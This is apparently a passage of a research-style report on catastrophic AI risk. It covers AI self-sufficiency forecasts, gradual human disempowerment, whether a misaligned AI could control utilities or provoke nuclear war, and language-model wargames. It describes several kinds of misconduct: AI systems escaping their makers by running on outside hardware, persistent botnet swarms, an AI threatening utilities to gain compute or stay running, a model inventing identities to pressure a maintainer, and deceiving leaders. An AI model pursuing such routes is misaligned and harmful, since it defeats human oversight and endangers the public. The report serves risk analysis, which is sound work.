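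Lee's experience as a reporter also makes him cautious. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where small wheeled robots were delivering lunches. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company that makes them has grown a great deal since then, but the robots still aren't everywhere. Waymo's self-driving cars could handle 99% of situations about ten years ago, but nobody could predict how long the remaining errors would take to fix.

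Cotra thinks robots are more likely to be limited by their "brains" than by their hands and motors. If so, AI's rapid progress in desk work suggests that robots could improve quickly, since better AI could make existing bodies much more useful. If hands and motors are the main limit, that progress is weaker evidence, although AI could help engineers design better ones. Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most jobs, though the world's machines might first need bigger knobs.

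Lee expects companies to automate 95–99% of a job with specialised machines and hire a person for the rest. This is a problem for Cotra's argument that profit will drive automation to completion. A firm that has replaced 99 of its 100 workers may save very little by replacing the last one, but an AI could not survive without people until that worker was replaced too. Commercial pressure to automate could therefore fade before AI became self-sufficient. A misaligned AI would have its own reason to automate the remaining work, but it would have to do so without people noticing, or after it had taken control.

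### Estimates of when AI could sustain itself

In a later Planned Obsolescence post, Cotra describes three milestones in AI's replacement of people. AI reaches *adequacy* in a sector when it could keep producing something, however badly, without humans. Farming is a long way from this, because the tractors would stop without people. AI reaches *parity* when removing the AI would slow the sector down more than removing the people would. It reaches *supremacy* when removing the people would increase output, as in chess, where a human partner no longer helps a computer win.

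She applies these milestones to AI research and to *AI production*, which covers everything needed to make and run AI systems, from chip factories to power plants. She would not be very surprised if AI had already reached adequacy in research. Self-sufficiency is close to adequacy in production, so it comes before parity and well before supremacy.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
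| Cotra | Self-sufficient AI | Possible within 5 years of January 2026, more likely than not within 10 |
| Cotra | Parity in AI production | Median of mid-2032 |
| Redwood Research | Parity in AI production and in winning wars | Median of late 2034 |
| Lee | Self-sufficient AI | Median of 50 years, under 10% within 20 years, 10–20% never |

The two parity estimates come from Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, published in early 2026. Its forecasts account for ordinary regulation but not for aggressive government efforts to slow AI down. Redwood moved its dates earlier after AI agents did what looked like three to twelve months of useful work on large programming projects whose results were easy to check.

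That is good evidence about programming but much weaker evidence about mines and power stations. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also predicts that AI will speed up progress less in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments. However, Cotra's January forecast and Redwood's came before most of the rise in Remote Labor Index scores, and Lee's long estimate is based on the history of robots that ran much less capable software.

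The forecasts from Cotra and Redwood are not independent, because Redwood borrowed her definition of parity and compared its dates with hers. The more informative disagreement is between them and Lee, over whether better AI can overcome the usual delays in building and maintaining machines. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, is at the fast extreme. According to Rodriguez, he expects superintelligent systems to create a robot economy within months. Cotra also takes seriously the possibility that superintelligent AIs could bypass humanoid robots by inventing tiny self-replicating machines, which Lee suspects would take decades to develop.

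Lee and Cotra agree on what would change their minds. Lee would expect self-sufficiency sooner if humanoid robots became cheap, durable and numerous faster than he predicts. Cotra would expect it later if general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next few years, or if people kept doing the same share of the work in chip factories and power stations. She would especially like to track how many people AI still needs. An AI that relied on a million people would find it hard to control them all, but one that relied on a few hundred might need only a small group of willing or coerced helpers.

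### Losing influence without a takeover

Most people could lose their influence long before AI could manage without any human labour. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well largely because they need people to function. People influence these systems deliberately when they vote or boycott a company. They also have influence because the systems need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and so have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative. As AI takes over those roles, the influence that comes from being needed disappears and deliberate influence weakens. This could happen even if no AI plotted against anyone and each one did what its owner asked.

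American workers receive about 60% of national output as pay, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of that output. If AI replaces workers, people have less to spend and companies have less reason to make what people want. A company that kept humans in charge of its decisions might lose business to one that didn't. Wages might not give much warning. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model in which wages rise at first, while some tasks still need people, and then collapse before automation is complete.

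Governments, too, would need their citizens less. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to states funded by oil revenue, which can ignore people whose taxes they don't need. Even a dictator currently depends on police and soldiers who might refuse an order or join a revolt. Automated security forces would remove that check and could stop protests before they grew.

The argument about culture is more speculative. Harmful ideas have always needed living people to spread them, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems could keep such an ideology going without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues cite "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in 2023, as an early and fairly harmless case of a cultural pattern that spreads through machines. People wrote about Sydney online, the text entered later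 training data, and models from other companies now adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative* disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have less and less say in what happens. In *absolute* disempowerment, people struggle to obtain necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy, much as in Critch and Tsimerman's farmland story. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly end in extinction.

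Extinction seems much less likely than relative disempowerment if the AIs obey people. Feeding everyone would take a tiny part of an automated economy's output, and somebody with authority over an AI would probably order it to feed them. People would starve only if everyone with that authority refused or nobody had it any longer.

### Ownership, voting and law

People who own the AI companies could live on the profits after their labour had lost its value, and governments could tax those profits to support everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this might keep people prosperous, but reply that it would make citizens dependent on the state when it no longer depended on them. Owners would also have little control if they could not follow what their AI systems were doing with the money.

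People's share of wealth could shrink even if nobody took anything from them. Suppose that people and AI systems each start with half of all wealth and earn the same return, but people spend 3% of their wealth every year while the AIs reinvest everything. After 50 years the people's share is

$$\frac{0.97^{50}}{0.97^{50}+1}\approx 18\%.$$

They could still be much richer than when they started. This would require AIs to own wealth, which the law does not currently allow. Salib and Goldstein's proposal to let AIs own property, meant to give AIs a reason to keep the peace, would make it possible.

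Voters could also notice what was happening and stop it. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so a government does not necessarily abandon its citizens when it gains another source of income. But Norway still needs people to work in its hospitals and serve in its army, and today's workers support pensions partly because they expect to retire. AI could remove many of the ways a government depends on its citizens at once, which no democracy has yet experienced.

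Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that voters could act in time. A country that restricted AI might fall behind its rivals, and AI companies would have more and more money to influence politicians. Laws could remain in force while AI systems drafted and interpreted them in ways few people understood. These pressures are real, but some attempts at control might still succeed, because countries have reasons to keep control of their own armies and courts even when they are competing with one another.

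Sienicki and Sienicki argue that handing work to AI does not disempower humanity if people keep the right to make the important decisions, have something to replace the AI with, and have institutions that can change the arrangement. For example, a government that let an AI run its tax office could take the work back if it still had people who knew how to do it. The danger is that these means of reversal could disappear. Kulveit and colleagues describe one way this might begin, as people stop learning skills they expect AI to replace.

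*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose power. But mass unemployment could interrupt that progress by causing strikes, political upheaval or a fall in the consumer spending that pays for new data centres. If Lee is right about the last few per cent of physical work, the people who keep the power stations running would also have a lot of bargaining power during such a crisis, which they might use for everyone's benefit or only for their own.

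## Whether an AI could control electricity, water and communications

An AI that needed people to run its power stations might still be able to cut off everyone else's electricity. People who warn about this describe an AI "hijacking" a power grid or "taking over" the internet, and those words can mean four different things.

*Entry* means the AI gets into a computer system, where it can read files or run programs without permission. *Disruption* means it stops or degrades the service the system supports. *Lasting control* means it decides who gets the service, and can keep deciding while the owners try to regain control. *Delegation* means the owners hand over control themselves.

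An AI that broke into a utility's computers would have gained access, and if it interrupted service it would have disrupted the utility. To control the utility, it would have to keep it running, decide who received service and prevent the authorities from taking it back. The owner might also put the AI in charge, believing it would manage the utility well.

To take over through utilities, a superintelligence would have to gain lasting control of them, have people delegate that control to it, or cause a disruption so severe that people never recover. Most of the evidence about present AI systems concerns gaining access to computer systems.

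### Amodei's warning about the internet

The best-known recent warning comes from Dario Amodei. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, he imagined a swarm of agents about as misaligned as those that had attacked Hugging Face in July, but more capable. He worried that after another six to twelve months of progress, such a swarm might be able to take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet" (a collection of computers that someone controls without their owners' permission) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

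The word "persistent" makes Amodei's passage a warning about lasting control of computers, but not of the services that depend on them. Some past botnets contained millions of machines, and most of the owners noticed nothing. The passage doesn't mention electricity or water. *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, suggested that a takeover of the internet could mean attacks on power grids, water and transport, though attacking a power grid falls far short of controlling it.

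Amodei's botnet would cause enough financial damage to count as a catastrophe under the $100 billion threshold that Saeri and colleagues used, even if nobody died. For comparison, a faulty software update from the security firm CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. The insurer Parametrix put the direct loss to the largest American companies at $5.4 billion. Amodei's figure is dozens of times larger, though the two don't cover the same set of victims. Technicians had to repair many of the computers by hand, and nearly all were working again within about ten days. Recovery from a persistent botnet could be harder because it might disable the repaired computers again.

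Security specialists disagreed about the warning, according to *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026). Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel thought that swarms could already do many billions of dollars of damage. Numa Dhamani of iVerify called a takeover of the whole internet nearly impossible because the internet runs on so many different networks and technologies. She thought it more useful to ask "what 'take over' means operationally". Greg Notch of Expel compared the idea to science fiction, whose writers don't have to show how a concept becomes reality.

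Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, said that a swarm of AI agents needs a model and a lot of computing power, whereas an ordinary botnet costs little to run once it has infected its machines. He called this dependence "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". The company behind a commercial model can notice the swarm and cut it off, and somebody has to provide the computers to run a freely available one.

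Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of new technologies, described how an AI might escape its makers' control. It could run on outside hardware, either by paying for it or by using it without the paying customer noticing, and then its makers "can't unplug" it. This seems possible for a while on a modest scale. But a very capable model needs expensive servers, whose owners have more reason than the owner of an infected home computer to check who is using them. The Hugging Face incident gives little confidence in those checks, since OpenAI took eight days to discover that its own agents were inside another company's servers.

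### What the British tests measured

AISI tests hacking ability on *cyber ranges*, simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into and take over by itself. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", an attack on a small and weakly defended company network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

Company networks are a limited guide to utilities, which also have *industrial control systems*, the computers that operate physical equipment such as pumps and switches. AISI has a range for these too, called "Cooling Tower". *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, after every earlier model had failed. This is the most relevant result for electricity and water, but with only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be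 anywhere between about 7% and 65%.

The December result is clearer. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder range with stronger security and no planted way in. Specialists had spent five months building it, and AISI's chief executive had expected it to remain unsolved for much longer.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
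| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | all 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

These figures come from Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The headline refers to the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. A model with a 78% success rate would succeed twelve times in a row only about once in twenty tries, so GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate under these conditions is probably higher than 78%.

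Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists three conditions that favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the model from helping with hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. The missing safeguards matter less in a scenario about a misaligned AI than in one about a criminal using the model, because such safeguards mainly block harmful requests from users and might not constrain a system acting on its own goals. The other two conditions make the result harder to apply to a real network.

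*OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the range as the office network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, so it isn't a model of a utility either, despite its name. The models showed they could break into a well-built network and get far inside it. They did not have to keep a service running, or keep their access while staff tried to remove them.

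AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's view that both models meet its "Critical" threshold for hacking. OpenAI defines this threshold as the ability to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, real-world critical systems without human help, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. The name does not refer to critical utilities, and a model could meet the definition without being able to operate a power grid even briefly.

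*Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) describes an exercise in which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had its own staff attack a water facility and a government organisation. They got into both. The water facility quickly noticed the intrusion, isolated it and stopped it from going further, while the government organisation failed to act on its security alerts. Two organisations can't represent a whole country, and an AI might attack far faster than CISA's staff did. Still, the exercise is evidence that a break-in at a real water facility need not lead to disruption if its defenders are watchful.

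### What officials expect

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's adviser on computer security, warned in *Cyber chief* (November 2026) that the country would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. The NCSC blamed years of "tech on the cheap" for leaving organisations exposed.

According to the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), AI is unlikely to fundamentally change the aims of hostile groups, but highly likely to make them faster, more efficient and able to work on a larger scale. Those groups want money, secrets or an advantage in a conflict. Their attacks would cause disruption at worst, and few of them have any reason to disable a utility permanently. The forecast is therefore good evidence that human attackers will put utilities under more pressure, but only indirect evidence about a misaligned AI, which would have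 the same tools available.

So far the change has been modest. On 3 November, officials reported record numbers of newly discovered software flaws but had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks using them, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) adds that none of these attacks relied on new kinds of weakness. In the Zero Energy result that followed, however, the models did original research. The NCSC told every organisation in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that its calculation of risk had changed.

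### How past outages ended

No AI has caused a large blackout by itself, but people and accidents have caused several, which show what disruption is like and how it ends.

| Event | Who was affected | How long it lasted | How service returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, December 2015 (cyberattack) | About 225,000 electricity customers | Up to about 6 hours | Staff drove to substations and restored power by hand |
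| Colonial Pipeline, United States, May 2021 (criminals demanding a ransom) | Drivers and airports in the area where the pipeline carries about 45% of the fuel | 5 days until restart, a few more until supplies were normal | The company checked its systems and restarted the pipeline |
| Spain and Portugal, April 2025 (technical failure, no attack) | Most of nearly 60 million people | Up to about 16 hours | Operators restarted power stations in stages, with help from France and Morocco |

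The largest of the three, the Iberian blackout, was an accident. Assuming each Ukrainian customer represents two or three people, and everyone in both places went without power for the maximum time, people lost roughly 300 times as many hours of electricity in the Iberian blackout as in the Ukrainian attack. A modern grid can therefore fail across two countries without a superintelligence causing it. It can also recover overnight, as this one did even though much of the phone and internet service in Spain and Portugal failed during the blackout.

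The Ukrainian case is the closest to an AI hijacking a utility. Its attackers were well resourced, and the United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over it. The attackers broke in and disrupted the grid but held it for only a few hours, because the staff had another way of operating it, although the companies' control centres were still not fully working more than two months later. A second attack, in December 2016, cut off power to part of Kyiv for about an hour. Neither attack gave the hostile state anything like lasting control.

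The criminals who broke into Colonial Pipeline reached only its business computers, but the company shut down the pipeline because it couldn't be sure how far the intrusion had spread. Thousands of petrol stations then ran dry, partly because frightened drivers filled up all at once. An AI might similarly cause a good deal of disruption without tampering with any physical equipment, because cautious operators would shut down their own systems.

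None of these outages lasted long enough to threaten a society. Hurricane Maria caused a much longer one in Puerto Rico in September 2017. It destroyed much of the island's grid, and the last customers waited about eleven months for electricity. A George Washington University study attributed 2,975 deaths over about five months to the hurricane and its aftermath, many of them after the storm had passed. This was a terrible loss, but it was about 0.09% of a population of 3.3 million, far short of extinction. Puerto Rico also had outside help. If every country lost power for a year, nobody would be able to send generators and food, and the death rate could be many times higher. Even then, people who already live without a grid would have the best chance of surviving.

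### Obstacles to lasting control

Manual operation is the most important obstacle, as the Ukrainian blackout showed. An AI can send a false command to a switch, but someone at the switch can usually disconnect it from the network and operate it by hand. To prevent that, the AI would need robots or human helpers there, which again raises the question of whether it could manage without human labour.

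The variety of equipment is another obstacle. Suppose that a country has 100 separate utilities and that an AI has a 95% chance of success at each of them, independently of the rest. Its chance of controlling all 100 is

$$0.95^{100}\approx 0.6\%.$$

Dhamani's doubt about the whole internet follows the same logic. But an AI with these odds would still control about 95 of the 100, and few countries could function normally with the remaining five. As Jack Nelson of the software company Ivanti told Sabin, a swarm "does not need to be perfect to be dangerous." The utilities also wouldn't be fully independent, because many organisations rely on the same suppliers, as the CrowdStrike failure showed.

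An AI would also need electricity to run, communications to connect its copies, and usually water to cool its computers. Data centres have backup generators, but most keep only enough fuel for days, so an AI that blacked out a whole continent would soon shut itself down. Unless it had its own power stations or didn't care whether it survived, it would need enough control over these utilities, beyond the ability to disrupt them, to cut off its opponents while keeping its own supply.

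Defenders also have AI, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei expects well-directed AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against careless or malicious ones. Some evidence already supports this. Richard Horne, who leads the NCSC, noted that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month.

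His colleague Dave Chismon is less hopeful about the near future. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports his view that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker's AI can keep trying after it fails, but a power company's defensive AI can cause a blackout by wrongly isolating a healthy substation. Utilities also have to test software changes before installing them on equipment that must keep running. This disadvantage may shrink as defensive AI becomes more reliable, but it would be much more serious if the AI guarding the utilities were a copy of the misaligned one.

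### Many sites at once, and threats

An AI could overcome some of these obstacles by acting in many places at once. The Ukrainian companies had enough staff to visit their affected substations within a few hours. But if an outage affected 2,000 sites and the country had 100 repair crews, each able to restore two sites a day, the repairs would take ten days. They would take longer if the AI could interrupt service again at restored sites.

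This makes a long disruption more plausible, but it doesn't give the AI control. Crews would restore hospitals and waterworks before shopping centres, and after the first few days they would leave equipment disconnected from the network. That would put the service out of the AI's reach, but it would also make the service worse, because operators would lose much of their ability to balance supply and demand remotely. Whether people could make this change quickly enough depends on how much warning they had.

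Threats might be more useful to an AI than destruction, because both sides benefit from a utility that still works. Colonial Pipeline paid its attackers about $4.4 million, although they had never controlled the pipeline. A government that saw a 10% chance of losing $100 billion would do better financially to grant any demand that cost it less than $10 billion. An AI could demand far less than that, and might ask for more computing time or only to be left running.

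However, a threat reveals that the AI is hostile and has access to something important, which gives every government a reason to search for it and shut down the data centres it might be using. Paying criminals ends the matter, at least for a while, but a government that gave in to an AI would have to expect more demands from an opponent that was growing stronger. The threat also works only while the AI keeps its access. Blackmail therefore looks more promising as a way for an AI to gain time than as a way to rule, unless it was already very hard to switch off.

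### Handing over control

Manual operation, varied equipment and watchful defenders matter much less if utilities put an AI in charge themselves. Staff would teach it how the equipment works, engineers would connect it to machines of every make, and security teams would treat its commands as legitimate.

Utilities have good reasons to let AI run their systems. An AI could balance supply and demand on a grid with many solar panels and batteries faster than any person, and could spot a leaking water main sooner. Related industries have already begun handing over control. In 2018 Google let an AI directly control the cooling of several of its data centres, which saved energy, though staff could take back control at any time. Utilities also face the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe in business and government.

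In December 2025, CISA and the Australian Cyber Security Centre, with agencies from several other countries, published guidance on AI in industrial control systems. It advises operators to keep people responsible for safety decisions and to make sure the equipment can fail safely if the AI goes wrong. The advice is sensible but not binding, and a person who approves hundreds of an AI's decisions a day may stop examining them.

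Delegation offers some protection at first, because each utility can choose a different supplier. That protection could be weak if most utilities bought systems based on the same two or three models. A single misaligned model could then end up running much of a country's electricity and water without breaking into anything. In that case, the 95% in the earlier calculation would describe something closer to a single chance that the model was misaligned everywhere at once than to 100 separate attempts.

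The handover would also be slower than an attack and easier to see, because each step would involve contracts, budgets and people with the authority to refuse. The most important safeguard is that the utility can still run without the AI, a condition Sienicki and Sienicki set for delegation in general. The Ukrainian crews could restore power in 2015 because they knew how to operate the substations by hand. A company that has relied on an AI for twenty years may have no such crews left, and may not find out until it needs them. It can avoid this by regularly running the service with the AI switched off, as hospitals test their generators. These drills cost money and make the service worse for a few hours, so a company under pressure to cut spending will be tempted to drop them.

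## Whether an AI could bring about nuclear war, and what would follow

Nine countries together own more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. They guard these weapons far more closely than any power company guards its switches, because a missile launch, unlike a power cut, cannot be reversed. But an AI might not need to control a weapon to cause a nuclear war, because it could mislead the people who do.

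The literature describes four ways AI could lead to nuclear war. An AI might take control of the weapons itself, or it might mislead or provoke leaders into using them. A government might give an AI a part in its nuclear decisions. Or governments might fight each other over AI, which could happen even if every AI did exactly what its owner wanted.

### How nuclear command and control works

*Nuclear command and control* means the people, rules and equipment a state uses to detect an attack and to decide on, order or prevent the use of nuclear weapons. American officials usually include communications and call the whole system NC3. John Shanahan, a retired general, describes it in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* as the means "through which Presidential authority is exercised".

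In the United States, satellites detect the heat of a missile launch and radars then track the missile. Officers judge whether the warning is real and brief the president, who alone can order a nuclear strike. The president uses codes to prove their identity, and crews check that the order is genuine before carrying it out.

The weapons must always work when the right person orders their use, and must never work otherwise. These two demands conflict, because each extra check on an order makes a false one less likely to get through and a genuine one more likely to fail. Suppose that an order has to pass $n$ independent checks, each of which wrongly accepts a false order with probability $a$ and wrongly blocks a genuine one with probability $b$. Then

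$$P(\text{false order passes})=a^n,\qquad P(\text{genuine order fails})=1-(1-b)^n.$$

If an order must pass three checks, each with a 1% error rate, a false order gets through one time in a million and a genuine one is rejected about 3% of the time. The one-in-a-million figure assumes the checks are independent. If any false order that passes the first check also passes the other two, a false order gets through one time in a hundred.

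Leaders have to decide quickly because a missile can travel between continents in about half an hour. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), they have traditionally had roughly 15–30 minutes to verify an attack and choose a response. Submarines reduce this pressure, because a country whose submarines could still retaliate after an attack can wait for proof that one has happened. Shanahan's article warns that AI able to locate submerged submarines reliably could erode confidence in that ability to retaliate.

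### What people contributed in two false alarms

On 9 November 1979, data meant for a training exercise got into the live warning system at the North American Aerospace Defense Command, and its computers showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Fighter aircraft took off, as did the president's flying command post, without the president on board. Officers checked with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected nothing, and concluded within about six minutes that no attack was under way.

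On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. An article published by the World Economic Forum (2018) describes the siren in the bunker and the word "Launch" on the screen in front of the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov. Petrov reported a malfunction. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, he knew the system was new, and the ground radars showed nothing. He later said he had been only about half sure he was right. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the false alarm.

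Petrov's reasoning would not have helped in 1979, when the screens showed an attack of the size everyone feared. What the two cases have in common is that people used information from outside the system that had raised the alarm. Some arithmetic shows how much difference that can make. If $p$ is the chance of a real attack on a given night, $f$ is the chance of a false alarm, and the system never misses an attack, then the chance that an alarm is real is

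$$P(\text{attack}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}.$$

Let $f$ be one in 1,000. The alarm has only a 1% chance of being real on a quiet night, when $p$ is one in 100,000, but a 91% chance during a severe crisis, when $p$ is 1%. If separate radars that would detect 99% of real attacks then show nothing, the chance in the crisis falls to about 9%. Leaders who have a few minutes to check can therefore undo most of the effect of a false alarm.

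This calculation doesn't require a human. A well-designed AI could weigh the evidence the same way, and might do it better than a frightened officer. But an AI that relied on the same faulty data as the alarm could repeat the alarm's mistake with great confidence. The historical record is good evidence that human judgement can stop a disaster, but it is a biased sample for estimating how often it would, since nobody would be studying a false alarm that had led to a full nuclear war.

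### RAND's study of extinction

Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon published RAND's study, "On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence", in May 2025. They examined whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try. They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed, and then tried to disprove it. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the study's conclusions, but its title misdescribes the method, which was scenario analysis rather than wargaming.

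| Case | Conclusion about extinction |
|---|---|
| Nuclear war | "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction" |
| Engineered diseases | The team could not tell whether extinction was likely, and could not rule it out |
| Deliberate overheating of the climate | A true threat of extinction, though it was unclear what AI would contribute |

In all three cases, the team thought extinction implausible unless somebody intended it. Even then, an AI would have to meet the rest of Vermeer's four requirements, such as being able to run without human maintainers.

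The study's sentence about "existing constraints" concerns extinction, which is much harder to cause than nuclear war. It does not show that safeguards would stop an AI from causing such a war, though people sometimes cite the study for that claim. An AI that tricked a leader into a nuclear strike would not need to want everyone dead or to survive the war itself, so it could lack two of the four requirements for extinction and still cause the worst disaster in history.

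Vermeer and his colleagues considered three ways in which AI might lead to nuclear use. A government could deliberately introduce AI into nuclear decision-making, an AI could deceive people with authority over the weapons, or it could gain unauthorised control of them. They discussed unauthorised control as a future possibility if nuclear safeguards were weak at the time. In its reply, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that campaigns on such dangers, interprets the full study as treating both deception and unauthorised control as serious risks. It also calls RAND's overall conclusion vastly overconfident.

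### Taking control of weapons

There is little public evidence that an AI could seize nuclear weapons. According to AI Frontiers, one study found that nuclear command systems have for decades "synthesized automation but not autonomy", and that AI is unlikely to make a material difference to them. In the British tests, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into every simulated network, but those networks represented an ordinary company's office computers and did not include the separate equipment, codes or human crews that protect nuclear weapons.

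Much remains uncertain because governments keep the details of these protections secret. The secrecy makes an attack harder, but it also prevents outside researchers from checking whether the protections would hold. RAND's conclusion is based on existing constraints, and a superintelligence would by definition be far more capable than any attacker the designers had in mind. Seizure still looks like the least likely of the four routes for current AI, mainly because people have to take part in a launch.

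### Misleading or provoking leaders

An AI could get around all these protections by misleading a leader, since the order would come from someone authorized to give it. RAND's study distinguishes "soft" disinformation (political messages that persuade leaders a nuclear strike is necessary) from "hard" disinformation (false technical data or signals).

According to AI Frontiers, AI-generated fakes have already misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers, and American and Pakistani leaders have reacted to such images and spread them online. None of those images persuaded anyone to use a nuclear weapon. A leader considering a nuclear strike risks far more than the embarrassment of sharing a fake picture, so that leader has strong reasons to ask for confirmation, and the others involved have strong reasons to object.

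The 1979 and 1983 alarms show that confirmation can work well, but also that it would be weakest during a crisis, when leaders already think an attack is fairly likely and weak evidence could convince them. An AI might also contribute to the crisis without mentioning nuclear weapons. In a chapter on military AI and global catastrophe, Maas, Matteucci and Cooke outline six ways that AI used in, around or against nuclear weapons and their command systems could make escalation more likely.

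Deception seems the most plausible way for an AI acting on its own goals to cause a nuclear war. It requires skill with language, which AI systems have, and no physical access to a weapon. In July 2026, the Mythos 5 model tried something similar on a trivial scale when it invented identities to pressure a software maintainer, but it failed because the maintainer refused. Persuading a government to start a nuclear war would be far harder, and an AI would have little control over what happened next.

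### Giving an AI a part in the decision

An AI Frontiers article argues that no government will let a machine decide on a nuclear launch. Political leaders are confident in their own judgement and would not give up the most important decision of their lives. Only 3% of Americans think people should trust information from AI "almost all of the time", so a president who proposed this could expect to lose office. Authoritarian leaders are even less inclined to share power. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, has the authority to order a launch. The article also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, which found none for nuclear decisions.

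There are also technical objections. Nobody has data from a nuclear war between two armed states to train such a system on, and an enemy could try to manipulate the information the system receives. Armed forces need AI to find hidden missile launchers, but they don't need it for this, because most nuclear targets are large and planners choose them in advance.

This argument is persuasive about a machine with sole authority, but leaders have delegated part of this decision to other people before. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower authorised some American commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if an attack left them unable to reach him. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, which could pass the power to launch to a few officers in a bunker if the leadership fell silent during a nuclear attack. Soviet designers considered a fully automatic version and rejected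 it, which supports AI Frontiers' view. But both governments delegated authority because they feared they would have no time to act.

AI Frontiers itself gives a reason why that fear may return. New missiles that glide and manoeuvre towards their targets could cut the time for a decision to less than ten minutes. The effect may be smaller, because satellites can still see the rockets that launch these weapons, but any loss of time makes automating part of the process more tempting. A state might also automate so that its enemies think nobody could stop its retaliation. Payne (whose wargames appear below) cites survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz in which nuclear threats seemed more credible when automated systems backed them, because they left less to human control.

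An AI could also influence the decision without any authority over it. Suppose it sorts satellite data, estimates the chance that an attack is real and recommends a response. A president who has eight minutes left and sees 97% on a screen formally has complete control but has little basis for disagreeing. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported that an expert meeting organised with the Future of Life Institute found "significant space" for policies to reduce the risks of AI in NC3, as well as areas in which AI could be useful. One plausible use is catching errors, if the AI gives people a second opinion and they can still see the original evidence.

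### Wargames with language models

Researchers have tested how language models behave when they play national leaders in a crisis. In an early study from 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models run imaginary countries. Each simulation had eight countries, all run by copies of the same model, and lasted 14 turns. All five models tended to escalate, sometimes abruptly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The most violent was a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to behave well.

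*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and a more elaborate game. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers loosely based on those of the Cold War. There were 21 games, with a total of 329 turns. Each model played each of the other two six times and a copy of itself once.

Each turn, both players assessed the situation and predicted what the other would do. Each then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models saw only verbal descriptions of them. Occasionally the game replaced a model's choice with a more violent one to represent an accident. The opponent saw the result but did not know it was an accident.

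| Model | Nuclear threats or alerts | Reached the level of tactical nuclear use or higher | Reached the level of threatening strategic strikes or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

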